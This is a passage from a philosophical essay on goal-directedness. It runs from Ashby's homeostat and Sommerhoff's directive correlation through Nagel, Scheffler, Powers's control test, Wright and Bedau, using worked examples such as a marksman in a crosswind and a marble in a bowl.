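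His machine, the homeostat, had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. When a magnet swung away from its central position, its unit sent a current to the other three. This moved their magnets, which in turn affected the first. Each unit's settings determined how strongly and in which direction the incoming currents acted. With some settings, all four magnets returned to the centre after a push. With others, each movement made the next one larger, and the magnets swung further and further from the centre.

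Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, which gave the machine 390,625 possible combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so nobody had chosen them to suit a particular task. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and moved that unit's switch to the next position. The switch kept moving at regular intervals until the magnet came back.

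In one test, Ashby used a single unit connected to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away, the switch moved once, and the new setting brought the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In a test with two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second. The machine then reached a setting that reversed the effect of the second on the first, which cancelled his change.

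He also tried complications that he had not thought of when he built the machine. He tied two magnets together with a glass fibre so that they had to move as one. The system became unstable, then changed its settings until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because its new settings depended on the fibre.

### The test of altered machinery

The homeostat recovers from the kind of tampering that James thought would leave a machine permanently doing the wrong thing. Ashby compared it with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If someone connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot responds to a slight roll by increasing it until the plane crashes. The homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but its settings would begin to change when the roll reached the limit.

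The error-correcting object on the line, which moves by k times its distance from 10, shows the difference. If it starts at 0 with k = 0.5, but crossed wires make it move the wrong way, the error grows from 10 to 15 and then to 22.5. An added rule could replace k with a random value whenever the error exceeds 20. If the new value is −0.5, the crossed wires make the object move towards the goal, and the error falls to 11.25 and then to about 5.6. If the new value makes the error grow instead, the rule replaces k again.

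Perry's misconnected thermostat would have gone on heating the garden all winter. A homeostat controlling the furnace would change its response as the house got colder, and would keep a response that worked. Its settings therefore depend on their results, which was Perry's condition for speaking of purpose. But the homeostat doesn't get better at finding settings that work. When Ashby reversed the single unit's connection a second time, he restored the original arrangement, for which the original setting would have worked. The switch had no record of that earlier success and went on to the next positions. Tolman's rats, by contrast, entered fewer blind alleys with practice.

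Ashby argued that brains meet the test in the same way. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm, and rejoined them the wrong way round. Once the nerves had regrown, the monkey moved its arm clumsily, then gradually recovered essentially normal movement. Ashby pointed out that, for the brain's cortex, this operation is much like rebuilding a box so that the monkey must push a lever it used to pull. What counts as machinery or surroundings therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. To apply his theory, Ashby had to assume that abnormal walking disturbs the brain enough to set off changes in its connections. The monkey's recovery is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that the changes were random.

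The homeostat can recover from changes to its connections, but if someone cuts the wire to the relay, it never starts searching. The search may also take too long. If 20 parts each have an even chance of finding a workable setting, and all 20 must be right at once, the search will take about a million trials on average, or 12 days at one trial per second. Ashby recognized that random search alone was inadequate for large, fully connected systems, and in later chapters he adds variables that stay constant for part of the time, which lets the system adapt piece by piece. The system must also survive its trials. An aeroplane that tries out connections at random, for example, needs enough altitude to recover from the bad ones.

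Ashby interpreted *Stentor* as an ultrastable system because it keeps changing its behaviour until it escapes the irritating particles. James's frog would also fit this description. A simple feedback device would press against the closed end of the jar for ever, but an ultrastable one would try something else when its oxygen ran low, and might happen to swim down. Ultrastability therefore provides a mechanism for the frog's behaviour, but not for that of James's Romeo, who goes to find a ladder before he has suffered any harm.

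### Where the limits come from

The homeostat's limits also determine its goal. If its settings change whenever a quantity leaves the range from 0 to 5, the machine will find settings that keep the quantity in that range. If Ashby moves the limits to 15 and 20, it will keep the quantity between those instead. In another of his examples, a mobile machine seeks bright places. With a red filter over its light detector, it seeks red places and avoids green ones, and a green filter reverses this.

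Ashby could also impose a goal by training. He pushed one magnet, wanting a second to move the opposite way. If it moved the same way, he forced a third magnet past its limit, which made the settings change. After two such punishments, the second magnet moved as he wanted.

The homeostat finds its own means, since nobody picks the successful setting in advance, but its designer set the end by fixing the limits it must stay within. Ashby thought natural selection could have set such limits in animals, because an animal whose behaviour changed before its condition became fatal would be more likely to survive. Jonas could still say that the homeostat only imitates this, because a magnet 45 degrees from the centre does the machine no harm.

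In a note to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Jeffrey Goldstein attributes the homeostat's reorganization purely to its built-in randomization, not to any inborn tendency to change itself. Ashby would have agreed, since he held that the complete machine, including its switches, follows fixed laws, and that its changes look spontaneous only to someone who can see the magnets but not the switches.

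### Does every system select?

In a passage from the same 1962 paper, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, Ashby drew the much broader conclusion that any isolated system that obeys fixed laws will eventually develop "organisms" adapted to their surroundings. He reasoned that systems in general go to equilibrium, and that most of a system's possible states are not equilibria, so a system that settles moves from a larger set of states to a smaller one. Ashby argued that because the system leaves some states and stays in others, this process is selection in a purely objective sense.

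Ashby's premise is too general, and his argument covers at most the systems that do settle. A counter that runs from 0 to 9 and starts again obeys fixed laws, but it never settles, and it returns to every state it leaves. Von Bertalanffy's equations likewise allow endless growth and repeating cycles as well as steady states.

For those systems, the conclusion is true but weaker than it appears. In Ashby's sense, the leaking tank selects a depth of 3 and a burning house selects ashes. Ashby had noticed the problem ten years earlier, when he wrote that a tendency towards stability "would mean little" in an inert system. He thought it meant much more in a brain, where remaining stable requires complex activity. But an animal's most stable state is death, so even in a complex system a stable state is not always a success.

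The homeostat returns to the centre because of its relay. Without it, a magnet with bad settings would swing to the end of its travel and stay there, which is also an equilibrium. The relay responds to that equilibrium by changing the settings until the machine settles into another one at the centre.

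## Sommerhoff's directive correlation

The leaking tank would count as purposive under a definition based only on plasticity and persistence. Gerd Sommerhoff, a German-born science teacher in Oxford, proposed a more exact definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He wanted to describe in physical terms what makes living things look purposive, without assuming that they have minds. Okasha reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that the philosopher Ernest Nagel approved of this aim because it could lead to one account covering people, organisms that can't form intentions, and inanimate systems.

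Sommerhoff defined a relation he called directive correlation. Roughly, it holds when a response fits the environment over a range of circumstances and a later result depends on that fit.

### The definition

The definition has four terms, spread over three moments:

- The coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common", is an earlier condition that influences both the environment and the response.
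- The environmental state is how things stand in the surroundings at a later moment.
- The response is what the system does at that same moment.
- The result comes later still, and the environmental state and the response produce it together.

The response is directively correlated with the environmental state, with respect to that result, if:

1. The coenetic variable could have had other values within some set.
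2. A different value from that set would have changed both the environmental state and the response.
3. The actual pair of environmental state and response leads to the result, and so would every pair that the other values would have produced.
4. Mismatched pairs, which combine the environmental state from one case with the response from another, would not lead to the result.

A marksman who fires in a crosswind can meet all four conditions. He looks at a flag, points the rifle slightly to one side and fires. The coenetic variable is the wind at the moment he looks. It influences how far the air will push the bullet, because the wind keeps blowing, and it influences his correction, because he sees the flag. Suppose the push is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 units, where negative numbers are to the left, and he can correct by the same five amounts. The bullet hits when the push and the correction add up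 to zero. Otherwise it misses by their sum:

| Correction | Push −2 | Push −1 | Push 0 | Push 1 | Push 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | hit | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | −2 | −1 | hit | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | hit | 1 |
| −2 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | hit |

Perry's formula for compensatory adjustment uses the same sum. Sommerhoff's definition also includes the common cause and the pairs that would have occurred had the wind been different.

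Five of the 25 pairs succeed, but a single shot shows only one of them. Suppose the wind pushes by 1, the marksman corrects by −1 and the bullet hits. Someone who ignored the wind but fired a bent rifle that always throws the bullet 1 unit left would also have hit. The two shooters would have had different results in other winds. The marksman would have corrected by −2 if the push had been 2, and by 1 if it had been −1, so all five of his pairs lie on the diagonal. The bent rifle's pairs all lie in the row for −1, which contains only one hit.

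By the same test, Romeo's straight walk to Juliet is directively correlated with the layout of the garden if he would have reached her by a different route had the garden been laid out differently.

An observer can test such claims only by waiting for other circumstances or creating them. There are 3,125 ways to assign one of five corrections to each of five winds, and only one makes every shot hit. Someone who has seen the marksman hit in all five winds therefore has good evidence of directive correlation. A hundred hits in the same wind would be much weaker evidence, because the bent rifle could also have produced them.

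The fourth condition excludes results that would have happened anyway. If the target is so wide that a miss of 4 units still counts as a hit, all 25 pairs succeed, and the marksman's corrections make no difference. Taken literally, however, the condition also excludes cases in which his corrections do matter. If the target allows a miss of 1 unit, 13 pairs succeed, including some in which he corrects slightly too far, but he still has to adjust his aim because no single correction works in all five winds. It would be enough to require that some mismatched pairs fail and that no fixed response succeeds over the whole range of winds.

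In this scheme, causes always come before their effects. The wind influences the push and the correction, which together produce the hit, and the hit influences neither. James needed an idea of the end to explain how an agent's movements come to suit that end. Sommerhoff requires only that the response and the environment have a common cause, and that they would have matched in other circumstances too. The coenetic variable is this common cause, rather than the end or a picture of the end. In the example it is the wind, which a marksman has to allow for whatever he is shooting at.

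### Degrees of directedness

Sommerhoff's definition requires a stated range of conditions, which James had left out, and the size of that range measures how directed the behavior is. A novice who corrects properly for wind pushes of −1, 0 and 1, but not for stronger winds, is directed over three values, while the expert is directed over five. Someone who allows for those five winds and also for four distances to the target has to correct for 20 combinations of wind and distance.

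The degree of directive correlation differs from the success rate. Suppose the push is 0 on 60 days out of 100, −1 or 1 on 30 days, and −2 or 2 on 10. The novice hits on 90 days and the expert on all 100. A shooter who never corrects hits on 60 days without any directive correlation, because his response doesn't vary. An observer who counts hits in mostly calm weather may therefore overrate him.

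Comparing degrees is straightforward when one range contains another, as the expert's contains the novice's. But a shooter who can manage only winds from the left and one who can manage only winds from the right cover the same number of values, and neither is more directed than the other. The count also depends on the units. Measuring the wind in steps half as large gives nine values instead of five for the same range. It is even less clear how to compare a shooter's range of winds with a frog's range of jars. So the definition can rank some systems, but it doesn't give a single scale of purposiveness for all of them.

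An index to Ashby's journal, ashby.info's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, lists entries on the idea from 1958 to 1963, beginning with an attempt to restate it in set theory. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), applies to the marksman's table. Each wind requires a different correction, so a shooter with only three corrections can hit the target in at most three winds, however skilful he is.

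Sommerhoff's directive correlation explains how the two halves of James's criterion, the fixed end and the varying means, are connected. James treated them as separate requirements. But if no single response succeeds in all the circumstances, anything that reaches the same end in all of them has to vary its response. Varying means therefore follow from reaching a fixed end under changing conditions, and are not a second sign of mind.

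### Seconds, lifetimes and generations

The definition does not limit the time between the coenetic variable and the result. Sommerhoff used this to treat behaviour, learning and evolution as cases of one relation.

The marksman corrects for the wind in seconds. Suppose he gets a new rifle whose sights throw every bullet 1 unit to the right, and over days of practice he acquires a habit of aiming 1 to the left. The coenetic variable is now the error in the sights, which influences where later bullets will go and, through the misses he sees, his habit. If the wind then pushes by −2, he needs a correction of 1, because the sights contribute 1 to the right. His reading of the flag supplies 2 and his habit supplies −1. The same shot therefore involves two matches, made over very different lengths of time.

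In evolution, directive correlation can span many generations. The mountain hare in Scotland turns white in winter, which makes it hard to see against snow. The coenetic variable is the climate over a long stretch of the past, which influences both whether snow lies on the hills today and, through natural selection, the hares' coats. Nobody can rerun the hares' history in a different climate, but Irish mountain hares, which live where snow seldom lies for long, mostly stay brown. When a mild winter leaves the Scottish hillsides bare, a white hare's coat doesn't match the ground.

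The distinction between time spans also helps with the dispute over headless frogs. On either side's view, the position of the acid is the coenetic variable for a particular wipe, because it influences both where the irritation is and where the foot goes. Lotze's explanation adds a longer correlation, between the frog's trained habits and its body before the operation. Amputation upsets this correlation, since the first movement suits a foot that is no longer there. Directive correlation can exist whether the switch to the other foot is a fresh adjustment or another old habit. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether Pflüger or Lotze was right, but it does identify which earlier events an experimenter would need to vary.

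One objection is that the definition covers too much when applied over long spans of time. It then includes an animal's white coat, which is not an attempt to do anything. Okasha agrees with the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr that such fixed features are not goal-directed. One can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Sommerhoff can accept this if he treats directive correlation as common to all adaptation, and goal-directed behaviour as the cases in which the organism's activity is the response. Directive correlation alone would then not define purpose.

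The difference matters even when the response is a movement. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright took the goal of this behaviour to be fairly constant light, which an experimenter can check with artificial lamps. He thought its function was to keep the plankton's oxygen supply constant. Okasha suspects the biological advantage is more likely something like avoiding predators.

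In Sommerhoff's terms, these are two directive correlations with different results. Over minutes, the light at the surface influences both how bright each depth is and how deep the plankton swim, so the light around them stays constant. Over generations, past danger from predators in bright water influences both the danger there today and the plankton's inherited response to light, so fewer get eaten. A lamp over a tank with no predators would still drive the plankton down, which shows what they respond to now but not why they inherited that response.

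### The marble in the bowl

So far the definition seems to distinguish a marksman from a bent rifle, but it doesn't yet exclude simple physical systems that settle down. If someone releases a marble on the side of a bowl, it rolls back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom. Let the coenetic variable be the place of release. A moment later, the marble is some distance from the bottom, and a force is pushing it back. Treat the distance as the environmental state and the force as the response. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the force is proportional to the distance and points the other way, so in suitable units the pairs are:

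| Distance from the bottom | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force along the bowl | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

These are exactly the marksman's five successful pairs. A different release point would have changed both the distance and the force, and every such pair would have brought the marble to the bottom. Some mismatched pairs would fail. For example, a marble 2 units to the right would move further away if the force also pointed right. No fixed force would bring the marble to the bottom from both sides. The marble qualifies under the looser version of the fourth condition.

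The independence condition is meant to exclude the marble in a bowl. The environmental state and the response must be able to vary separately, so that simple physical law does not tie the value of one to that of the other at the same moment. In the marksman's case, a push of 1 can occur with any of the five corrections, because he might misread the flag or sneeze. All 25 pairs are possible, and he keeps to the five that succeed. But when a marble is 2 units to the right in a given bowl, gravity and the slope allow only one force. The other 20 pairs can't occur in that bowl, so the marble doesn't avoid any failures by keeping to its five.

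Nagel adopted the condition under the name "orthogonality", as Okasha explains. On Nagel's view, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organized, and orthogonality supplements his two other requirements, plasticity and persistence. His example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* places Nagel among the early defenders of the view that talk of goals can in principle be replaced by talk of mechanisms. On this view, biologists could still say that kidneys retain water in order to keep the blood diluted, but they could also explain this without mentioning a goal.

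The independence condition is important to that programme. Without it, Nagel's replacement for talk of goals would also apply to marbles, and there would be little reason to think he had explained what is special about kidneys.

### Could the response have been different?

Okasha calls the condition "somewhat obscure", and the phrase "able to vary separately" is hard to define precisely. If the marksman's brain obeys fixed laws, then given everything about him and the flag, he could not have chosen any other correction. His correction is then no more independent of the wind than the marble's force is of its position. We can call the correction and the wind independent only if we leave out some facts about his brain.

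Someone defending the marble can do the same with the bowl. If we leave out the bowl's shape, a marble 2 units to the right might be on a slope of any steepness, or on an upturned bowl that sends it further away. The force and the distance are then independent too. The verdict depends on which facts we hold fixed when we ask what else might have happened, and neither the laws of physics nor the table of pairs determines which facts those should be.

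A more practical version of the condition would ask whether an experimenter can give the system a false signal. Leave the structure alone, and try to produce the response that belongs to a different environmental state. For example:

- If someone turns the flag by hand, the marksman corrects for a wind that isn't blowing.
- If someone holds a lighted match near a thermostat, the furnace stays off although the house is cold.
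- If a doctor gives a healthy person the hormone that tells the kidneys to retain water, they retain it even when the blood is already too dilute.
- If someone lifts the float in Ktesibios's water clock, the valve shuts although the water is low.

In each case, something carries information from the environment to the response, and the experimenter can interfere with it. The experimenter cannot similarly make a marble on the right of a bowl respond as if it were on the left. Pushing the marble with a finger adds a second force but doesn't change the force already acting on it. The leaking tank fails the test for the same reason.

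This version still leaves the observer some choice of variables. Iron near a compass can make the needle point away from north. The iron has supplied a false signal if the result is that the needle points north, but not if the result is that the needle lines up with the magnetic field around it, which it still does. So an observer has to specify the result before applying the test. Ashby had reached a similar conclusion about the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. But once two observers agree on the result and on what to leave alone, they can carry out the same experiment and compare what happens, which they couldn't do with only the phrase "could have varied".

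Another question is why the marble should be excluded at all. Okasha points out that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they already knew which processes are goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and judged definitions by whether they matched those judgments. If the only argument for the independence condition is that marbles obviously have no goals, someone who sees the marble as a very simple goal-directed system can drop the condition. Ashby may have had some sympathy with this view. He summarized one of his 1961 journal entries as "Getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation", which suggests that he was looking for a way to connect the two rather than separate them.

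A better argument is that the condition identifies cases in which the match itself needs explaining. Imagine two tanks. One is the ordinary leaking tank. The other has an electronic depth gauge and a motorized valve, set to let water out at the same rate as the first tank leaks. The depth follows the same equation in both, so they behave identically if someone only adds or removes water. But an electrician could have connected the second tank's valve the wrong way round, so that it shut when the water was high, and the tank would have overflowed. The fact that the valve opens at the right times therefore needs explaining, and the explanation is that somebody connected it properly. For an animal, the explanation may be learning or natural selection. In the leaking tank, the laws of fluids already explain why more water leaves when the water is deeper.

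The two tanks are a problem for anyone who wants to recognize purpose from behaviour alone, as Rosenblueth and Wiener did. The condition separates tanks that an observer could not tell apart by pouring, however much they poured. The observer must interfere with the gauge to find the difference, and so must know or discover that there is one.

Nagel has the same difficulty. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it. According to Okasha, Nagel's main objection was that we can't observe such programs, so our judgments about goals must rest on something else. This objection led Nagel to look for a purely behavioural definition. But we can't observe the independence of two variables by watching a process either. Okasha replies on Mayr's behalf that how we recognize a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. Nagel could use this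 reply to defend the independence condition, but only by giving up his main objection to Mayr.

### Aimed shots and guided ones

Okasha groups Sommerhoff with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow because they all look for goal-directedness in how a system works rather than in a mind. Their accounts differ over feedback, which Sommerhoff's does not require. Nothing corrects the marksman's bullet once it has left the barrel, but the shot is still directively correlated with the wind, because his aim allowed for the wind when he fired and would have allowed for a different one. A snake's strike is directively correlated in the same way, so Sommerhoff avoids the contradiction that such strikes caused in the 1943 essay.

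The anti-aircraft device that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build fits the definition equally well. The coenetic variable is the aircraft's path during the seconds before firing. It influences both where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives and, through the device, where the gun points. A successful device would have matched the gun's aim to the aircraft's future position for a range of paths, even though nobody could steer the shell after it was fired.

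Feedback is one way to produce directive correlation. Suppose the object on the line has its goal at 10 and corrects the whole error in one step. It moves by 10 if someone puts it at 0, by 3 if they put it at 7, and by −20 if they put it at 30. Each starting position and its movement add up to 10, and a movement suited to a different starting position would leave the object somewhere else. If the object corrects only half the error at each step, the whole series of movements matches the starting position and brings the object as close to 10 as one likes.

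The marksman could also satisfy the definition by following a written list. If he carried a card with five flag positions and the correction for each, he would satisfy it over those five winds, even if he didn't understand why the corrections work. The definition therefore doesn't require him to work anything out, though some people expect that of purpose, and Hull's ranking of habits could meet it as easily as Tolman's map. The card has no correction for a wind that pushes by 3, whereas the feedback rule also works from positions that nobody listed. But this is a difference in range, and a longer card would cover more winds.

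Mayr thought that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise but isn't essential to it, and Sommerhoff's definition supports him on this point. Like the snake, the marksman can't correct for anything that happens after he acts, such as a gust that hits the bullet in flight. A guided missile would measure its position again after the gust and steer back. Each new measurement lets a recent disturbance serve as a coenetic variable, so the missile can match its response to events that happen after launch.

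## Plasticity, persistence and the question of which end

An observer must name a result before applying Sommerhoff's definition. Suppose the marksman shoots at a steel plate, and his corrections match the wind in the way needed for the bullet to hit. The plate rings whenever a bullet hits it, so his corrections also match the wind in the way needed for the plate to ring. The definition doesn't determine which result he is aiming at. The better-known definitions that use plasticity and persistence have the same problem.

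### Braithwaite's set of conditions

Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher of science, gave plasticity an exact meaning in his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Teleological Explanation* (1947). A system's present state and the conditions around it together determine a chain of causes and effects in the system. For a given goal G, collect every set of surrounding conditions under which that chain ends in G:

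V(G) = {conditions under which the chain ends in G}

Braithwaite called this collection the variancy. The system is plastic with respect to G if V(G) has more than one member.

Suppose a maze has a left and a right passage to food. An experimenter can leave both passages open, close the left one, close the right one, or leave both open and put a cage over the food. A rat that takes whichever passage is open gets the food in the first three cases, so V has three members. A wind-up mouse that always turns left gets it in the first and third. Taken literally, the definition makes the mouse plastic too, although it follows a fixed path and closing the right passage makes no difference to it.

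The philosopher Andrew Woodfield found a more general way to exploit this weakness, which Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, illustrates with a defective rat. The rat finds the food from only one starting state and wanders aimlessly from hundreds of others. But if we describe starting states so finely that moving a single molecule produces a new one, the rat succeeds from a great many of them. Kodaj answers that we must describe the start and the end in equal detail. But that rule also excludes a healthy rat, which never reaches the same end twice at that level of detail. A better repair uses Sommerhoff's mismatched pairs and counts two sets of conditions separately only if what the system does in one would fail in the other. The wind-up mouse and the defective rat then have one set each, while the healthy rat still has two, because turning left fails when the left passage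 is closed and turning right fails when the right one is.

Nagel required persistence as well as plasticity, though he expected a system to correct for disturbances only within limits. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau simplifies Nagel's main example, the water content of the blood. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When a mammal drinks or sweats, both rates change to bring the water content back towards 90 per cent. The system is plastic because it can return to that level from above or below, and persistent because it responds to each new drink or bout of sweating.

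Kodaj combines the two marks into a definition, on which something has G as its goal if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G. He thinks this excludes the marble in the bowl, because barriers on the inside of the bowl would stop the marble on its way down, whereas a hungry rat would look for a way round. But this requires a stricter sense of persistence than Nagel's. The marble does recover from a push, and most of what the kidneys and muscles do for the blood is likewise to correct for disturbances. If persistence requires finding a way round barriers, a thermostat isn't persistent either.

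### Scheffler's difficulty

A system that clearly has both marks may have them with respect to several results at once. Israel Scheffler raised this multiple-goals difficulty in 1959. With Kodaj's example of a rat that always defecates after feeding, the argument runs:

1. The rat ends up eating the food from many starting points and in spite of many obstacles, so it is plastic and persistent with respect to eating.
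2. Whenever it eats, it defecates afterwards.
3. So it ends up defecating from the same starting points and in spite of the same obstacles.
4. So it is plastic and persistent with respect to defecating.
5. If plasticity and persistence are enough to make a result a goal, the rat ran through the maze in order to defecate.

Choosing the result with the greatest plasticity makes the problem worse. If E always accompanies G, every member of V(G) also belongs to V(E), and V(E) may have further members. The rat in the maze gets the food in three of the experimenter's arrangements but reaches the far end in all four, because in the fourth the cage stops it only from eating. By Braithwaite's count, it is therefore more plastic with respect to reaching the far end than with respect to eating. Vague results have the greatest plasticity, because the rat will end up somewhere in the maze whatever anyone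 does. Requiring that some responses fail would exclude results that vague, but it would not exclude reaching the far end.

Kodaj replies that if the accompaniment is really part of the goal, as when the rat touches the food with its snout before eating, counting it as part of what the rat is after does no harm. If it is distinct, Kodaj adds, an experimenter can make one happen without the other, for example by preventing the rat from defecating after it feeds.

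The second part also depends on how the rat responds when the two results are separated. Separating them shows that one can occur without the other, but the rat remains plastic with respect to defecating over all the original conditions. The rat changes its route until it finds the food again if someone moves the food, but it runs the same route as before if someone prevents it from defecating and leaves the food alone. Wright's plankton are a similar case, since light, oxygen and danger from predators tend to change together in a pond unless someone uses a lamp to change the light separately.

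### Powers's test

The American engineer William T. Powers turned this kind of separation into a statistical test. He thought cyberneticians had looked for goals in the wrong place. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argues that engineers describe a control system by its output because its user cares about the output, but the system controls only what it senses. A car's cruise control, an example from *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, senses how fast the wheels turn and varies the fuel to keep that rate constant. The driver can predict when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will burn, because hills and headwinds change how much the car needs.

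A car's road speed is normally proportional to how fast its wheels turn, so either could be the cruise control's goal. But if a mechanic fits wheels that are 10 per cent larger, a car set to 65 miles per hour will settle at 71.5, with its wheels turning as fast as before. The cruise control does not correct the higher road speed.

In Powers's experiments, a person used a handle to move a cursor, a short bar of light, up and down a screen. A computer added a random disturbance that changed smoothly over time, so the cursor's position was the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. The person could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. In one experiment, Powers asked the person to move the cursor in a slow rhythm. Before the disturbance began, the handle and the cursor moved in the same rhythm, and an onlooker could not have told which movement the person was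 trying to produce. Once the disturbance began, the handle moved irregularly while the cursor kept to its rhythm.

He then put four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. One handle moved them all, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. The person chose one cursor and held it as steady as possible while the other three wandered.

To identify the chosen cursor, Powers compared variances. The variance of a quantity measures how widely it spreads around its average. If the handle's movements are unrelated to a cursor's disturbance, the cursor's variance should be the sum of the two. Suppose that the handle and the disturbance each have a variance of 100, so that the expected variance is 200. If the observed variance is only 8, the handle must have been cancelling most of the disturbance. Powers's stability factor is:

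S = 1 − √(expected variance ÷ observed variance)

In this case, S = 1 − √(200 ÷ 8) = 1 − √25 = −4.

The value is negative if the behaviour makes the quantity steadier than it would otherwise be, positive if the behaviour makes it less steady, and zero if it does neither. In Powers's simpler experiments, controlled cursors typically gave values from −4 to −9. Uncontrolled cursors gave values close to 0 in ten-minute runs but ranged from −1 to 1 in short ones, so a slightly negative value is weak evidence of control.

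In magnitude, the correlation between the handle and the disturbance, which the person couldn't see, was normally above 0.99, while the correlation between the handle and the cursor, which the person watched the whole time, was normally below 0.1. A psychologist looking for whatever best predicted the hand movements would have picked the disturbance and discarded the cursor, which the person was trying to control.

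Powers also asked people to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor. Many were baffled at first, but most eventually found something, such as keeping the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down. By-products of this control can make the test misleading. Suppose that each disturbance has a variance of 100 and the person keeps these two cursors perfectly level. Each cursor then follows the average of the two disturbances, which has a variance of 50. The handle's variance is also 50, so the expected variance of each cursor is 150, and its stability factor is 1 − √(150 ÷ 50), or about −0.7. The first cursor is steadier than chance would make it, but only because the person is controlling something else. The difference in height between the two cursors has an expected variance of 400 and an observed variance of zero.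 An observer therefore has to compare candidates rather than accept the first one that is steadier than expected.

The observer must also think of the right candidate. Powers counted 16 aspects of the four-cursor display that a person could control, one at a time. An observer who tested only the four cursors' positions might conclude that a person keeping two cursors level was controlling nothing.

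As a final check, Powers covered cursors with a strip of cardboard. Covering the controlled cursor ended the control, while covering the others had no effect. This check matters because a quantity may stay steady only through its connection with something else that the system senses. Nagel's example, the water content of the blood, may be such a quantity. Injecting concentrated salt solution into the blood makes the body retain water. Injecting urea also lowers the percentage of water in the blood but has much less effect on retention, because urea passes easily into cells and doesn't draw water out of them. The body seems to respond to the shrinking of certain cells, which usually accompanies a fall in the blood's water content.

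The test identifies what a system is holding steady now, which may be only a means to a further end. A volunteer may control the cursor in order to earn a fee. An experimenter could discover this by announcing that there will be no fee, but no amount of disturbing the cursor would reveal it.

### Wright's "because"

Wright answered by asking why the behaviour occurs. In the 1970s he proposed that something does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. The rat's run through the maze leads to both eating and defecating, but only the eating explains the run. Without food, the rat would not have learned the route, however often it defecated at the end. Perry had made a similar demand, which docile behaviour satisfies.

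Wright's condition is harder to apply to his own plankton, which were born with their response to light. Natural selection is the most obvious way the effects of diving could explain why they dive. If Okasha is right that the advantage probably lies in avoiding predators, plankton dive in bright water because diving tended to keep their ancestors from being eaten. Avoiding predators then meets Wright's condition, although Wright had said the goal was constant light.

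Wright's answer requires today's dive to occur because it will reduce the light. An experimenter could test this by putting a lamp underneath the tank. If the plankton swam down into the glare, they would only be following a rule such as "when it's bright, go down". If they swam up, they would reduce the light, but they might be following a slightly better rule, "swim away from the brighter side", with no more regard for the result. Unless an animal learns, it is hard to see how the effects of its behaviour can explain the behaviour except through its ancestors.

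Even a complete history may leave more than one answer. Suppose that diving takes plankton into dim water, where they meet fewer predators and so have more offspring. If the last effect explains why plankton dive, so do the earlier ones, because they led to it. Okasha thinks that choosing one effect in such a chain as *the* function of a trait is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of the goal.

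### Bedau's appeal to value

Bedau argues that definitions like Nagel's fail because they leave out value. His main examples are marbles and pendulums, which have plasticity and persistence but, in his view, no goals. Some defenders of Nagel's approach thought that such systems were merely too simple. In reply, Bedau imagines an increasingly complicated pendulum. It hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, and a magnet underneath gives it a second restoring force. He then adds a distant waterfall that powers the magnet and makes the temperature depend on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge, but he maintains that the pendulum still has no goal.

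Bedau then imagined the same marble and bowl as a creature's organ of balance. The creature keeps upright by keeping the marble at the bottom. The marble rolls as it did before, but its rolling is now good for the creature, and Bedau concludes that it has become part of a goal-directed system. By "good for" he means more than "helps to keep going". Water flowing into a draining bath keeps the whirlpool over the plughole going, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests. Water is good for a plant because a plant does have interests.

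The example shows that benefit can give the marble a function. It is less clear that benefit gives the marble a goal, since a stag's antlers benefit the stag but have no goal. Bedau says only that the marble is at least part of something goal-directed, and the rest of the creature may already have had the goal of staying upright.

Requiring that an end be good for the animal partly resolves Scheffler's difficulty, because it rules out useless by-products. Kodaj reports a formula that Bedau developed elsewhere. It says that a heart beats in order to circulate blood if it beats because beating contributes to circulation and circulation is good for the animal. Beating also makes a thumping noise, but this isn't an end because it does the animal no good. The formula doesn't distinguish between useful results, however. A meal, for example, gives a rat energy, water and salt, all of which it needs.

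Bedau's approach does have an advantage when a device malfunctions. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads 5 degrees too low. With the dial at 20, the thermostat holds the house at 25, and an observer who disturbs the temperature will see it return to 25. Bedau objects that Nagel's marks assign defective systems the wrong goal. He can say that the goal is still 20, because the owner wants that temperature. The same reasoning applies to a homing torpedo that turns back towards the submarine that fired it. Powers's test therefore seems to identify what a device is steering by, whereas Bedau's appeal to value identifies what the device is supposed to achieve.

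Kodaj objects that some goals have no value. He imagines a man, Steve, who sets out for no particular reason to count the blades of grass in his garden. Bedau had allowed for people who merely believe that their goal is worthwhile, which would cover someone who takes a useless medicine, but Steve doesn't believe that his goal is worthwhile. Insisting that he must see some value in it requires assuming that nobody ever pursues what they think is worthless. Bedau claimed only that value is necessary for a goal, not that it is sufficient, and a single case like Steve's is enough to refute that claim.

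### Measuring directedness by degrees

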